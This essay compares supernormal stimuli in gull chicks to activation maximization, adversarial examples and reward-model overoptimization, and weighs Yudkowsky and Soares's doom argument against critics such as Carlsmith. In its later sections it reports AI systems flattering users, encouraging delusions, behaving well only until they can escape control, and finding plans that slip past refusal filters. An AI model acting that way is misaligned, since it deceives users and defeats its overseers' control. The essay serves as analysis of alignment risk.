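# Adversarial Inputs and Maximally Activating Images as Supernormal Stimuli for Machines

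## Supernormal stimuli and inputs optimized against a network

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial input that triggers a stronger response than the natural input that the response evolved or was trained for. Biologists introduced the term in the mid-twentieth century to describe animals that favoured a dummy over the real object. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-Backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) collects cases that include female widowbirds, which favour males whose tails an experimenter has lengthened. Humans may respond to supernormal stimuli too, and a commonly suggested example is sucralose, which is hundreds of times sweeter than sugar.

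Artificial neural networks seem to have something similar. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture, into numbers through layers of simple arithmetic, and training sets the constants in that arithmetic. A computer can search the possible inputs for the one a trained network responds to most. The result is often a strange image or string of text that nobody would have put in the training data. Some writers take this as evidence that trained AI systems will want strange things, much as gull chicks in one experiment pecked harder at a painted stick than at a model of a parent's head. Others think it shows only that networks misread unusual inputs. Much of this argument relies on the comparison with animals, so it matters what the chicks did.

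### The gull chicks

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red patch on the lower half of its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food in response. In 1937 Friedrich Goethe offered chicks two stuffed heads, one in natural colours and one with the patch painted yellow. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) reports that two of the chicks pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other.

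Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist, collected such cases to argue that innate behaviour depends on only a few features of an object, which he called sign stimuli. A male stickleback attacks a crude model with a red belly far more than an accurate model without red. A robin holding a territory attacks a bare tuft of red feathers but ignores a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. If pecking depends on a few such features, an object that has more of them than any real gull might also draw more pecks.

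Tinbergen tested chicks with flat cardboard heads, varied the colour and position of the patch, and counted pecks. In 1950 he and his colleague Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a head with a long, thin bill than at a normal head. The most effective object was a thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, though it hardly looked like a gull.

Later accounts of the patch experiment simplify it. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts that Tinbergen left his original data sheets in Leiden when he moved to Oxford, and that ten Cate found discrepancies between them and the published versions. In the original data, a black patch drew more pecks than a red one. Tinbergen later attributed this to having presented the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins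 and colleagues (2009) built replicas of the models and repeated the experiment with both unequal and equal presentation. When chicks saw the red patch more often than the others, they lost interest in it, and it did not draw the most pecks. When they saw every model equally often, red drew the most pecks and the ranking of the others stayed the same. These results support the textbook conclusion, but Tinbergen never carried out the experiment he described.

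That replication tested the colour of the patch but not the rod. Ross-Smith tested the rod on chicks of the lesser black-backed gull, a close relative of the herring gull. The chicks had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. Ross-Smith counted their pecks over 30 seconds at a red rod 3 millimetres thick with three white rings, and at a card model of an adult head in profile. Among 31 chicks, the rod drew an average of 21.74 pecks and the head 17.13. Among another 22 chicks, the averages were 20.91 for the rod and 10.41 for the head. Among 22 others, they were 21.95 and 20.09, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

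The rod therefore drew between 1.1 and 2 times as many pecks as the head, depending partly on what else the chicks had seen that day. The rod's count barely changed between experiments, while the count for the same plain head almost doubled. In the experiment where the head did best, four of the other models combined three of the rod's four features (length, thinness, red colour, stripes), and Ross-Smith suspects that these models had raised the chicks' general level of pecking.

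Ross-Smith also added the rod's features to the ordinary head one at a time. White stripes raised the count by 6.68 pecks, red colouring by about 3.5, a doubled length by 0.64 and a thin bill by 0.09. Only the gain from the stripes was statistically clear. The four gains sum to about 10.95, and the complete rod drew 10.50 more pecks than the head. The chicks responded roughly as if the effects of the separate features added up.

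The feature that drew the most pecks is one that no gull parent has. Tinbergen and Perdeck had guessed that the rod resembles a parent's bill as a crouching chick first sees it, from underneath, but a card model of that view did no better than the profile. Ross-Smith finds some support for the idea that the rod resembles the ringed worms that parents feed to young chicks, but cannot rule out that the preference is an accident of the chick's nervous system. The preferred thickness also differs between species. The lesser black-backed chicks pecked most at rods about 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick, whereas laughing gull chicks favoured 9 millimetres, according to earlier work that Ross-Smith cites.

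The natural maximum is the strongest response that any ordinary, unoptimized input produces on a given measure. Relative activation is the response to an optimized input divided by the natural maximum, and an input is supernormal if its relative activation is above 1. The gull experiments meet this definition only approximately. Chicks pecked at card heads about as much as at real ones, so the card is a fair stand-in for a parent. But a strict test would compare the rod with the best of many real bills, and Ross-Smith compared it with a typical one.

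Learning can produce a similar effect within one animal's life, an effect psychologists call peak shift. An experimenter rewards an animal for responding to one stimulus, for example light of a certain wavelength, but not for responding to a nearby wavelength. Afterwards the animal responds most to a wavelength it never saw in training, shifted from the rewarded one in the direction away from the unrewarded one. Peak shift is probably the closer analogue for machines, because an image classifier also learns by contrast. Training raises its "dog" score on images of dogs and lowers it on images of everything else.

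### Searching for the strongest input

An experimenter working with chicks has to guess which models are worth painting, whereas a computer can search for images that strongly activate a network. The standard method is activation maximization, and researchers call the images it produces feature visualizations.

The search begins by choosing a unit, meaning one number that the network computes internally or as output, such as a neuron's activity or the score for the class "fox". The unit has the value f(x) on an image x, which starts as random noise. Because every step of the network's arithmetic is known, calculus gives the gradient of f, which is, for each pixel, how fast f would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The search shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises f, computes the gradient again at the new image, and repeats until f stops rising. The network stays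 fixed throughout this process, which is called activation maximization. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) contrasts it with ordinary training, which uses the same machinery to adjust the network while the images stay fixed.

Left to itself the procedure tends to fill the image with fine-grained static, so researchers usually add a penalty that keeps the picture plausible:

x* = argmax [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

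Here argmax means "the x for which the bracket is largest". R(x) measures how implausible the image is. One common choice is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is large for static and small for smooth pictures. The constant λ controls how heavily implausibility is penalized, and setting it to zero gives Evans's plain version of the formula. Another way to keep the picture plausible is to search only images that a second network, trained to generate pictures, can produce.

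In the classifier GoogLeNet, images optimized to activate units in the early layers show spots, grids and webs, while those for the middle layers show pointed dog snouts or the tops of screws. Evans likens these images to the superstimuli of animal research. They are simplified, they activate the network intensely, and they lie outside its training distribution, the range and frequency of inputs it was trained on.

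### Adversarial examples, fooling images and reward models

To make an adversarial example, an attacker alters an ordinary photograph to maximize the network's error or its confidence in some wrong class, while changing each pixel so little that people barely notice. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, note that this closely resembles feature visualization. Both methods increase a chosen output, but the attacker searches only among tiny changes to an existing picture. A common defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to fool it so that it learns to resist them.

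An adversarial example has to change which class scores highest, but the winning score can still be low compared with the scores of ordinary pictures. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat 12 points for "cat" and 8 for "dog", and an attack changes these scores to 9 and 10. The network now classifies the picture as a dog. But if the highest-scoring ordinary photographs of dogs reach 25 on the same unit, the altered picture has a relative activation of 0.4, so it is not a supernormal stimulus for "dog". Some adversarial examples may also exceed the natural maximum, but the definition does not require it.

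A fooling image is meaningless to people, but a network classifies it with high confidence. Its maker maximizes the probability that the network assigns to a class and doesn't have to stay close to an original photograph, so the main limit is the range of values a pixel can take. Whether the image outscores ordinary photographs again depends on the measure. Many ordinary photographs already receive a probability very close to the maximum of 1, so a fooling image can hardly do more than match them. The raw class score has no such ceiling, and the same image's score may be far above the natural maximum or below it.

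Reward models mostly score text. Developers ask people which of two answers from a language model is better, and train a network, the reward model, to predict these judgments by giving each answer a score. They then train the language model to maximize its average score, usually with a penalty on how far its writing drifts from what it produced before this training. The formula therefore has the same form as the one for images, with drift in place of R. With enough optimization, the score can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which researchers call overoptimization. An answer that scores higher than every ordinary answer is supernormal for the reward model in the strict sense, regardless of what a reader would think of it. "Grader" is the broader term for any procedure, learned or human, that scores an AI's plans or outputs.

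### A unit simple enough to work by hand

An example helps explain why optimized inputs can activate a unit so much more strongly than ordinary ones. Take an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a unit that multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Half the weights, chosen at random, are +0.01 and the rest are −0.01. Suppose that in ordinary images the pixels vary independently, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

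The average response is then 0, because the positive and negative halves cancel. Each product has a variance of 0.01² × 0.2² = 0.000004. The variances of the ten thousand products add up to 0.04, so the response has a standard deviation of 0.2. Nearly all ordinary images score between −0.6 and 0.6, and the highest score among 1.4 million would be only about 1.

Suppose every pixel shifts by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. That is between two and three of a screen's 256 brightness levels, a change hardly anyone would see. Each pixel adds 0.0001 to the score, so the total rises by 1, or five standard deviations. If positive scores get one label and negative scores another, the shift flips the label of practically every image that started below zero. For example, an image that started at −0.3 ends at 0.7, which changes its label but is still below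 the natural maximum.

If the size of the change is not limited, the highest-scoring image is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. It scores 5,000 × 0.01 = 50, and its relative activation is about 50. To a person, it looks like black and white noise.

Small contributions from individual pixels can add up to a large effect because an image has so many pixels. In an ordinary image, these contributions mostly cancel, and the typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of pixels. A search makes all the contributions add in the same direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of pixels. If the resulting pattern also predicted the right label on ordinary data, it would be a non-robust feature, meaning one that is useful in practice but can be reversed by a change that people barely notice.

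The penalty matters just as much. Let R(x) be the sum of the squared distances of the pixels from mid-grey. Each pixel of the best image then differs from mid-grey by 0.01/(2λ), or by as much as the pixel range allows if that is smaller. The response is 50 with λ at 0.01, 10 with λ at 0.05, and 1 with λ at 0.5. Depending on the λ the researcher picks, the same unit's response to the optimized image can be fifty times its response to the best ordinary picture or only equal to it. This makes a feature visualization hard to interpret when it is published without its penalty.

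### A unit in a trained network

The linear unit has random weights, but training fits a real unit's weights to patterns that occur in pictures, so ordinary images should do better on a real unit. Xiao and Kreiman measured how much more strongly a real unit can still respond to an optimized image than to ordinary ones. They designed their program, XDream, for neurons in monkeys' brains, where gradients can't be computed, so it doesn't use them. A generator network turns a list of numbers into a picture, the target unit responds to the picture, and a genetic algorithm breeds new lists from those whose pictures produced the strongest responses. Each generation has 20 pictures, so a run of 500 generations produces 10,000.

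For one output unit of CaffeNet, an image classifier, the response rose quickly and levelled off at around generation 300. Xiao and Kreiman also measured the unit's response to all 1,431,167 images in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs CaffeNet was trained on. The strongest response to any of these was 40.55, while the response to XDream's image was 72.42, a relative activation of about 1.79.

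Xiao and Kreiman tested 100 units from each of four layers in six ImageNet classifiers and in a network trained on photographs of places. XDream also exceeded the natural maximum for the vast majority of these units, by the widest margin in the later layers before the output. The photograph that most activates CaffeNet's "loudspeaker" unit shows a loudspeaker, while the optimized image has features reminiscent of loudspeakers but no realistic object.

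A ratio such as 1.79 depends on which photographs were tested and on the limits of XDream's search. The natural maximum is the highest response to any photograph tested, so with 10,000 photographs instead of 1.4 million it would usually be lower, and the ratio higher. The 72.42 is the highest response XDream found among the images its generator can make. Stronger images probably exist, because in the higher layers the search did somewhat better when it started from photographs that already scored well. There is also no single strongest image for XDream to find. Ten random starts reached nearly the same response with images that shared colours and shapes but differed pixel by pixel.

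Even so, 1.79 is far below 50. Some of the difference must come from the generator, which restricts the search to picture-like images, and some from the fit between trained units and real photographs. An input can drive a trained unit well above its natural maximum and still bear some relation to what the unit normally responds to.

### Activity, judgment and choice

These cases all fit the phrase "the input it responds to most strongly", but they differ in kind. XDream's picture raises a unit's activity, which is a number inside the network or at its output. An adversarial example changes a judgment about what the input is. A choice differs from both, because the system takes one of two or more options. CaffeNet labels pictures but doesn't choose among them. A language model makes a choice when it has to say which of two tasks it would rather do. Researchers can summarize many such choices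 in a fitted utility, which assigns each option a number so that the numbers predict which of any two options the model will take.

The gull experiments behind the analogy mix measures of activity, judgment and preference. Pecks per 30 seconds are closest to activity. For judgment, Ross-Smith cites a 1981 experiment in which Conover and Miller found that chicks gave peeping calls to models resembling a real head but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks took the rods for food. If so, the chicks did not mistake the object they pecked most for a parent. Ross-Smith also ran some trials that came close to offering a choice, with two red strips side by side, one plain and one with three white stripes. When the stripes were 3 millimetres wide, ten chicks pecked the striped strip 16.3 times on average and the plain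 one 1.4 times. This shows a strong preference, but because neither strip was a natural bill, it does not show that the striped one was supernormal.

High activity need not produce a wrong judgment, and a wrong judgment need not reveal what a system would choose if it judged correctly. Activity, judgment and choice are still related, because a system that chooses has to compute something about its options, and a neural network does this with units of the same general kind as CaffeNet's. People who expect trained systems to have strange preferences argue that natural inputs can raise the number that determines a choice only so far, and that some other input may raise it further. People who think only perception is brittle reply that a network can mistake static for a loudspeaker without having any preference for static. The two sides disagree about whether evidence about activity and judgment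 bears on choice at all.

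## The case that trained preferences have supernormal stimuli

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that trained AI systems will have strange preferences for much the same reason that people like artificial sweeteners. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like current techniques, would kill everyone. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that cares nothing for people and uses the world's resources for its own ends tends to kill them as a side effect, even if it doesn't hate them.

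Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what those ends would be. The reviewer jdp notes in *jdp reviews iabied* that the book never uses the word "paperclip", from the stock example of an AI with a pointless goal. The book's AI wants to fill the world with its "favorite things", which are probably not human beings as they exist now. These things are close to supernormal stimuli for a preference. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI whose drives match helpfulness under typical conditions, "but which would prefer other conditions and outcomes even more".

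### The argument in four steps

1. Training fixes a system's responses only on the inputs it meets in training.
2. Many different internal drives would produce the same good responses to those inputs.
3. The input or outcome that best satisfies such a drive usually lies outside the range that training covered.
4. A system that can create new options will reach that outcome.

Step 1 mostly describes the training method. A model starts as billions of random numbers. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains, each time the model answers, the training procedure adjusts every number slightly, according to whether that number made the right answer more or less probable. This procedure, called gradient descent, doesn't test the model's answers to questions it isn't asked in training.

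For step 2, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. In their online supplement, they list several motives that would get the barn painted: liking smooth and regular arm movements, bright colours, or approving looks from the owner. They expect the AI to end up with a mixture of these.

*IABIED Book Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, adds a real case. In 2022 researchers trained an AI on the video game CoinRun and rewarded it for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely collected it. In training, "go to the coin", "go to the end" and "go to a round thing" had all earned the same reward. The case shows that training can leave a drive undetermined, but it isn't an example of a supernormal stimulus, because the AI never found anything it pursued more strongly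 than the level ends it already knew.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when several drives fit the training data, gradient descent tends to find whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour right away. They compare this to a squirrel that hoards nuts by instinct, plausibly with no idea that this will feed it later. Storing food as part of a plan to survive the winter and reproduce would require a much more sophisticated brain, and the squirrel's ancestors had to survive winters before they could evolve one. Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots have already learned drives in this way. The training data fit "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" as well as "do what's genuinely helpful", and some models learned to flatter.

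Step 3 is partly arithmetic. The highest value of a function over all possible options can't be lower than its highest value over the options in the training data. The drive's errors determine how much higher it is and whether the best-scoring option is still any good.

Suppose a drive scores each option by its true worth to the designers plus an error, and training has made the error negligible on the options it covered. The system then chooses the highest-scoring of a million new options. Their true worth follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors follow an independent bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, and the top score will be about 15.4. On average, only a tenth of that, about 1.5, is true worth, and the rest is error. The best option is worth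 about 4.9, but another option scores higher. If the errors had a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option would be worth about 3.4.

In both versions the winner is still better than an average option. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a much darker conclusion, which requires either that the errors far from training be very large or that human values be easy to lose. They argue for both. *IABIED Book Review* summarizes the second claim as saying that human values are a tiny target among all possible goals, and that losing only a few of them, such as the value of conscious experience, could leave a future nobody would want.

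### Sucralose

Yudkowsky and Soares use sucralose as their human example of all four steps. *IABIED Book Review* retells their story of two aliens who try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. The first reasons that natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, so humans will care only about those and eat only what nourishes them. The second predicts that humans will have drives that merely went along with reproduction, such as a taste for pleasant food, and will keep them even after understanding where they came from. The second alien is right, since humans eat sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories, even though they have worked out the theory of evolution.

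*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* explains the mechanism using our taste for sweetness. Evolution could connect taste buds to an existing reward system far more easily than it could connect a concept of nutrition, which our ancestors' brains did not have. Sweetness predicted nutrition well enough among the foods available at the time. Then people learned to make new foods, and some of the tastiest are bad for them.

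The sucralose example conflates two claims. The first is that a drive can be satisfied when the thing it evolved to track is missing, and sucralose shows this clearly. The second is that the artificial thing satisfies the drive more than any natural thing could. Sucralose is a weaker example of this, because manufacturers dilute it until a diet drink tastes about as sweet as an ordinary one. Many people also choose the diet drink because they know it has no calories, so they aren't just responding blindly to sweetness. Ice cream, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, is closer to a supernormal stimulus, since it combines more sugar and fat than almost anything a forager could find. But it has plenty of calories, so it doesn't illustrate the first claim.

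Critics also doubt that evolution is the right comparison. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think gradient descent is more like learning in a brain. A child raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will quite predictably come to think so too. A LessWrong post, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, compares training to dog breeding, which adapted dogs to behave well in the environments people actually put them in, and argues that AI training does much the same.

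These are good reasons to expect a smaller gap between training and preference than the one between reproduction and a taste for sucralose, but they don't refute step 1. A dog bred to behave well in certain environments may behave differently in one its breeders never tried. Evolution is also only part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. They add that some oddities in an AI's preferences would appear only after it had reflected at length or built other AIs, by which time its developers might be unable to correct them.

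### What a search through inputs adds

Sucralose is a single example, picked with hindsight, and people needed a chemical industry to produce it. Optimized inputs are supposed to provide the evidence that this example can't. A researcher can find the maximum of a learned function today and see that it does not resemble what the training was for.

The first three steps apply to CaffeNet, the image classifier that Xiao and Kreiman searched. Its training fixed its scores only on photographs, and many other scoring rules would have labelled those photographs equally well. When Xiao and Kreiman used XDream to search beyond photographs, they found images that scored well above the best photograph. Gradient descent had set CaffeNet's parameters directly, which is the kind of fine control that Barnett and colleagues emphasize, but the highest-scoring images still were not photographs. This is a mild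 case, because the image optimized for "loudspeaker" still somewhat resembled a loudspeaker. Step 4 is missing, because Xiao and Kreiman, not CaffeNet, ran the search.

Some writers do start from this kind of evidence. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the same forum, presents adversarial examples as a hidden flaw beneath the apparent successes of deep learning. Yudkowsky and Soares give odd inputs a smaller role. In the part of their supplement that collects evidence of strange drives in current models, they discuss neither adversarial images nor feature visualizations. The closest items are about text:

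- Jailbreaks are prompts, often bizarre ones, that get a model to ignore its rules. Skilled users often find them within hours of a model's release, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that no company has managed to prevent them.
- GPT-5 wrote tortured prose that other language models took for delightful writing. They cite Christoph Heilig, a researcher at the University of Munich, who found that such prose could also fool models into thinking that a human had written it.
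- SolidGoldMagikarp, which the supplement mentions only to point readers to the book, is a username that had its own entry in the vocabulary of some GPT models but hardly ever occurred in their training text. Those models responded erratically to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from such cases that one has to watch an intelligence in strange and high-pressure situations to learn what it will pursue once it has matured. But some of these cases are weak evidence about preferences. A jailbreak shows that a model's refusals break down on unusual text, not that the model likes the text or the result. SolidGoldMagikarp shows only that a model can behave erratically on an input that rarely appeared in its training data. The prose is better evidence, because the models' learned judgments of it were high even though the writing was poor. Still, nobody had searched for the text that these models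 would rate highest, and a model can rate a text highly without wanting more of it.

### Networks trained to recognize mates

Biologists had a version of this debate in the 1990s. Females of many species prefer males with exaggerated features, such as very long tails, and a common explanation was that these features show that a male is healthy. In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses* (1993), Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak proposed a simpler explanation, that the preference could be a by-product of learning to recognize a mate at all.

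To test the idea, Enquist and Arak simulated small neural networks that stood in for a female bird's visual system. The networks received crude bird shapes on a grid of artificial receptors, and simulated selection favoured those that responded to males of their own species and not to other patterns. Enquist and Arak then showed the networks new shapes, and the networks responded more strongly to some exaggerated males than to the males from training.

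Nobody had rewarded the networks for preferring exaggeration. If a long tail separates the right males from the wrong ones, a network can respond more strongly to longer tails without making an error in training, because training includes no overlong tails that would correct it. The simulation therefore reproduces the first three steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument on a small scale, and like peak shift, it depends on learning by contrast.

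Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford replied in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* (1995) that networks this simple are poor models of real animals. This is a serious objection for birds, which have to recognize mates from many angles and distances and can use movement and song as well as shape. A bias that dominates a tiny network might hardly matter in a bird's brain. The objection matters less for machines, because the network itself is the thing under study. Xiao and Kreiman also found supernormal inputs in much larger networks.

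Enquist and Arak's simulation has another limitation that does apply to machines. They used the strength of the network's output to represent the female's choice of a mate. A modeller can stipulate that the two go together in a simulation, but researchers have to show that they do in a real animal or AI.

### From a score to a want

This is the weakest step in the argument. CaffeNet's unit responds more strongly to one picture than to another, but the network doesn't look for more pictures of the first kind or give anything up to see them. *Book Review*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the newsletter Changing Lanes, makes the more general complaint that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things at all.

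The best reply is that an AI that chooses among plans has to rank them, and training produces that ranking by the same method that produced CaffeNet's scores. If the AI then searches for the plan it ranks highest, it does to its own ranking what XDream did to CaffeNet. This would also answer an objection from Barnett and colleagues, who see no reason to expect that future AIs will operate in environments that select their inputs adversarially. The AI's own planning would do the selecting, without the hostile user that a jailbreak requires.

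The reply works only if the AI has something like a single ranking and searches hard for the option at the top. An AI might instead act on a collection of habits, none of which it tries to maximize. Even if it has a ranking, the maximum of one part of the system may poorly predict the maximum of the whole. For example, a spoonful of pure sucralose stimulates the tongue's sweet receptors far more than a dessert does, but people don't choose to eat it because they weigh sweetness against many other things. Their overall preferences presumably have a maximum too, possibly a strange one, but experiments on the receptors alone couldn't identify it.

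Yudkowsky and Soares offer one piece of evidence from models' behaviour, not just their scores. Chatbots have encouraged delusions in some users over long conversations, yet the same models describe such behaviour as harmful when asked about it in the abstract. They conclude that ignorance can't be the whole explanation, and suggest that the models may be pursuing some peculiar kind of user satisfaction. They also concede that a model six hours into a conversation may temporarily lose access to knowledge it can use elsewhere. That would be a failure of judgment, as proponents of the rival view would expect.

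Changing Lanes describes an Anthropic experiment that comes closer to showing a want. Models graded transcripts after learning that a negative grade would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author, and about 74% of their grades were positive. When a positive grade would lead to punishment instead, the figure fell to 3%. There is no reason to expect a plain classifier's grades to depend on their consequences. But sparing someone a punishment is an ordinary human motive. Barnett and colleagues similarly point out that people do the things in the supplement's main examples, which include blackmail, cheating and flattery. The argument needs a single system with both wants and strange maxima, but the evidence for wants mostly concerns familiar ones, and the clearest evidence for strange maxima comes from classifiers, which don't want anything.

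The claim that trained preferences have supernormal stimuli makes different predictions from the rival view that optimized inputs only fool a system's perception. If the rival view is right, these inputs should lose their appeal once the system perceives them correctly, and training that makes perception more reliable should get rid of them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, some will keep their appeal, just as people who know that sucralose has no calories still enjoy it. A model that could make such inputs for itself should also do so without prompting, and should give up other things to get them. The simplest test is to take an option that a search has optimized against a language model's choices, tell the model plainly what the option is, and let it choose again. If the model goes back to an ordinary option, the optimized one had probably only fooled it.

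## The case that only perception is brittle

People who think that only perception is brittle can compare an optimized input to a hunter's decoy. Hunters float painted wooden ducks on a pond, and wild ducks fly down to join them. The wild ducks want what other ducks on the water usually indicate, such as food and safety, and they mistake the decoys for real ducks. An image classifier doesn't want anything, so an image that fools it shows only an error about what is there. A more capable AI could make the same error and still have ordinary preferences about what it thinks the image shows.

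### How an error can look like a preference

A choice depends on what a system takes an option to be and on how much it values things of that kind. In a simple model, the appeal of an input x is

U(x) = Σ p(c | x) v(c)

Here c runs over the things x might be, p(c | x) is the probability the system assigns to c after seeing x, and v(c) is the value it places on c. A search for the most appealing input changes x, so it can change p(c | x) but not v(c).

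Suppose a robot chooses between pictures of what it might fetch, and values an apple at 5 and an empty plate at 0. It is 90% sure that a photograph shows an apple, so the photograph has an appeal of 4.5. It is 99.9% sure that a patch of static shows an apple, so the static has an appeal of 4.995 and a relative activation of 1.11. The robot will choose the static even though it values only apples. Once it learns that the patch is static, the patch's appeal drops to 0.

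In this model, no search can raise an input's appeal above 5, the value of an apple identified with certainty. Simple misidentification would therefore not explain a system that responded far more strongly to some input than to any real thing. But the limit disappears if the system also estimates quantities, because it might mistake the static for a thousand apples. So the strength of a response doesn't show whether it comes from an error or a preference.

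The two readings also differ about what happens as AI systems improve. Perceptual errors should become rarer as a system perceives better and has more chances to check, whereas a system with strange preferences would get better at satisfying them. One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that a classifier is raw perception, with no way to reflect on an error and correct it. The commenter adds that people handle unfamiliar situations not just by eyesight but also by experimenting, thinking about the results and telling each other what worked. If so, CaffeNet's odd maxima are weak evidence about a system that can check what it perceives.

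### Carlsmith's argument from classifiers

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, also draws some comfort from image classifiers, but he doesn't claim that only perception is brittle. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he says it's plausible that AIs built with current methods will have strange motives, and asks whether these are enough to cause a catastrophe.

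Image models misjudge adversarial examples that would not fool a person, so they evidently don't recognize cats the way people do. They are still reliable enough for many uses, including on pictures unlike those in their training data. Carlsmith suggests that an AI's motives might be similar. If the motives are strange, some possible input will produce strange behaviour, but a catastrophe requires the AI to encounter such an input in practice and respond by trying to seize power.

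Carlsmith illustrates this with two AIs. One cares about honesty, and the other about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The two concepts differ in certain cases, but they may still agree in all the cases that matter. Two people's ideas of honesty also differ a little, and we can often trust both people in an unusual situation.

He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about some of the most important cases. He accepts that if an AI optimizes extremely hard for long-term goals that are slightly wrong, the resulting world would be roughly worthless to people. He also expects that current methods won't get such goals exactly right, so developers should not use them to build an AI and leave it in charge of the future. Even relying on a smarter-than-human AI with strange motives to refuse power seems extremely dangerous to him, though he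 is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

Carlsmith wants developers to build a less ambitious kind of AI that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. These refusals concern actions, not long-term outcomes. Someone who refuses to lie in this sense won't lie now even if telling the truth will predictably lead them to tell five lies later. To refuse an action, the AI mainly has to recognize it as forbidden, which is a kind of classification.

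Carlsmith contrasts classifying cats with making the most cat-like image possible. He suspects that classification can succeed with a less accurate concept of a cat, because it doesn't push the concept to its extreme. When he asked current AI for a maximally cat-like image, the results were quite reasonable. But he leans towards a gradient search as the better test, since an AI may not know which image it would find most cat-like, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them. So he can accept the evidence from optimized images and still deny that it applies to an AI's refusals.

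The difficulty is that an AI may classify and optimize at the same time. If someone instructs it to make as much money as possible over ten years without breaking the law, it searches for profitable plans and uses its refusals to filter them. When its refusals rule out one harmful plan, it may find a similar one that they don't cover, a problem Carlsmith discusses as "nearest unblocked neighbor".

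This matters more when the AI searches through more plans. Suppose that 1 in 100 possible plans is dangerous, and that the filter wrongly passes 1 in 10,000 of the dangerous ones. One plan in a million is then dangerous and permitted. An AI that considers ten random plans per task will find such a plan in about one task in 100,000, while an AI that considers a million will find at least one in about 63% of its tasks. If seizing power helps with making money, the plan may also rank near the top. A filter that was "reliable enough in use" can therefore stop being so when the AI searches more, even though the filter is as accurate as before.

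In a related reply that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training because it would have more options. Carlsmith considers this plausible but avoidable. Developers could increase an AI's capabilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, and then test it at that fixed level before giving it more freedom. He puts most of his hope in AIs of intermediate ability, which have fewer ways to gain power and could help make their successors safe.

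He also complains that pessimists count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but do not count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. A commenter on his essay replies that good behaviour is weak evidence about a capable optimizer. An AI that wanted only reward would behave well while it could not escape its developers' control, and might stop once it could.

Carlsmith's argument depends on good behaviour carrying over to situations unlike training, and there is now some evidence that it can. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had trained its model Claude on a small set of conversations in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas. In a substantially different test setting, where the model itself faced a dilemma and could act through software tools, its rate of misbehaviour fell to zero. But a search for the worst scenario might still find misbehaviour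 that the test scenarios missed.

### What adversarial training repairs

If the problem is perception, training might fix it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Zack M. Davis, 2024) examines how far adversarial training does so. The title comes from a 2018 disagreement. Yudkowsky predicted that gradient descent would leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learned, places where special inputs break the intended labelling, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expected adversarial training to work with a large enough network and enough data, though he thought classifying every slightly altered image correctly probably takes more of both than classifying most of them correctly.

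Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its average error L on images x with correct labels y. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst nearby image instead:

minimize over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ no larger than ε ]

For each image, the training procedure searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that causes the largest error. It then adjusts the network to give the right label despite that change, and repeats the process.

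Davis describes a network that researchers trained in this way on handwritten digits. To change its answer, an attacker had to make changes that also mean something to people, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4. The network seemed to have learned something close to the digits people see. Davis concluded that ironing out the squiggles might be feasible, but warned against calling adversarial examples solved. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in the field, was less optimistic in a talk that Willison (2024) quotes. He recalled that the flaws were essentially trivial to find in principle, but that researchers had a very hard time finding defences that worked, despite thousands of papers.

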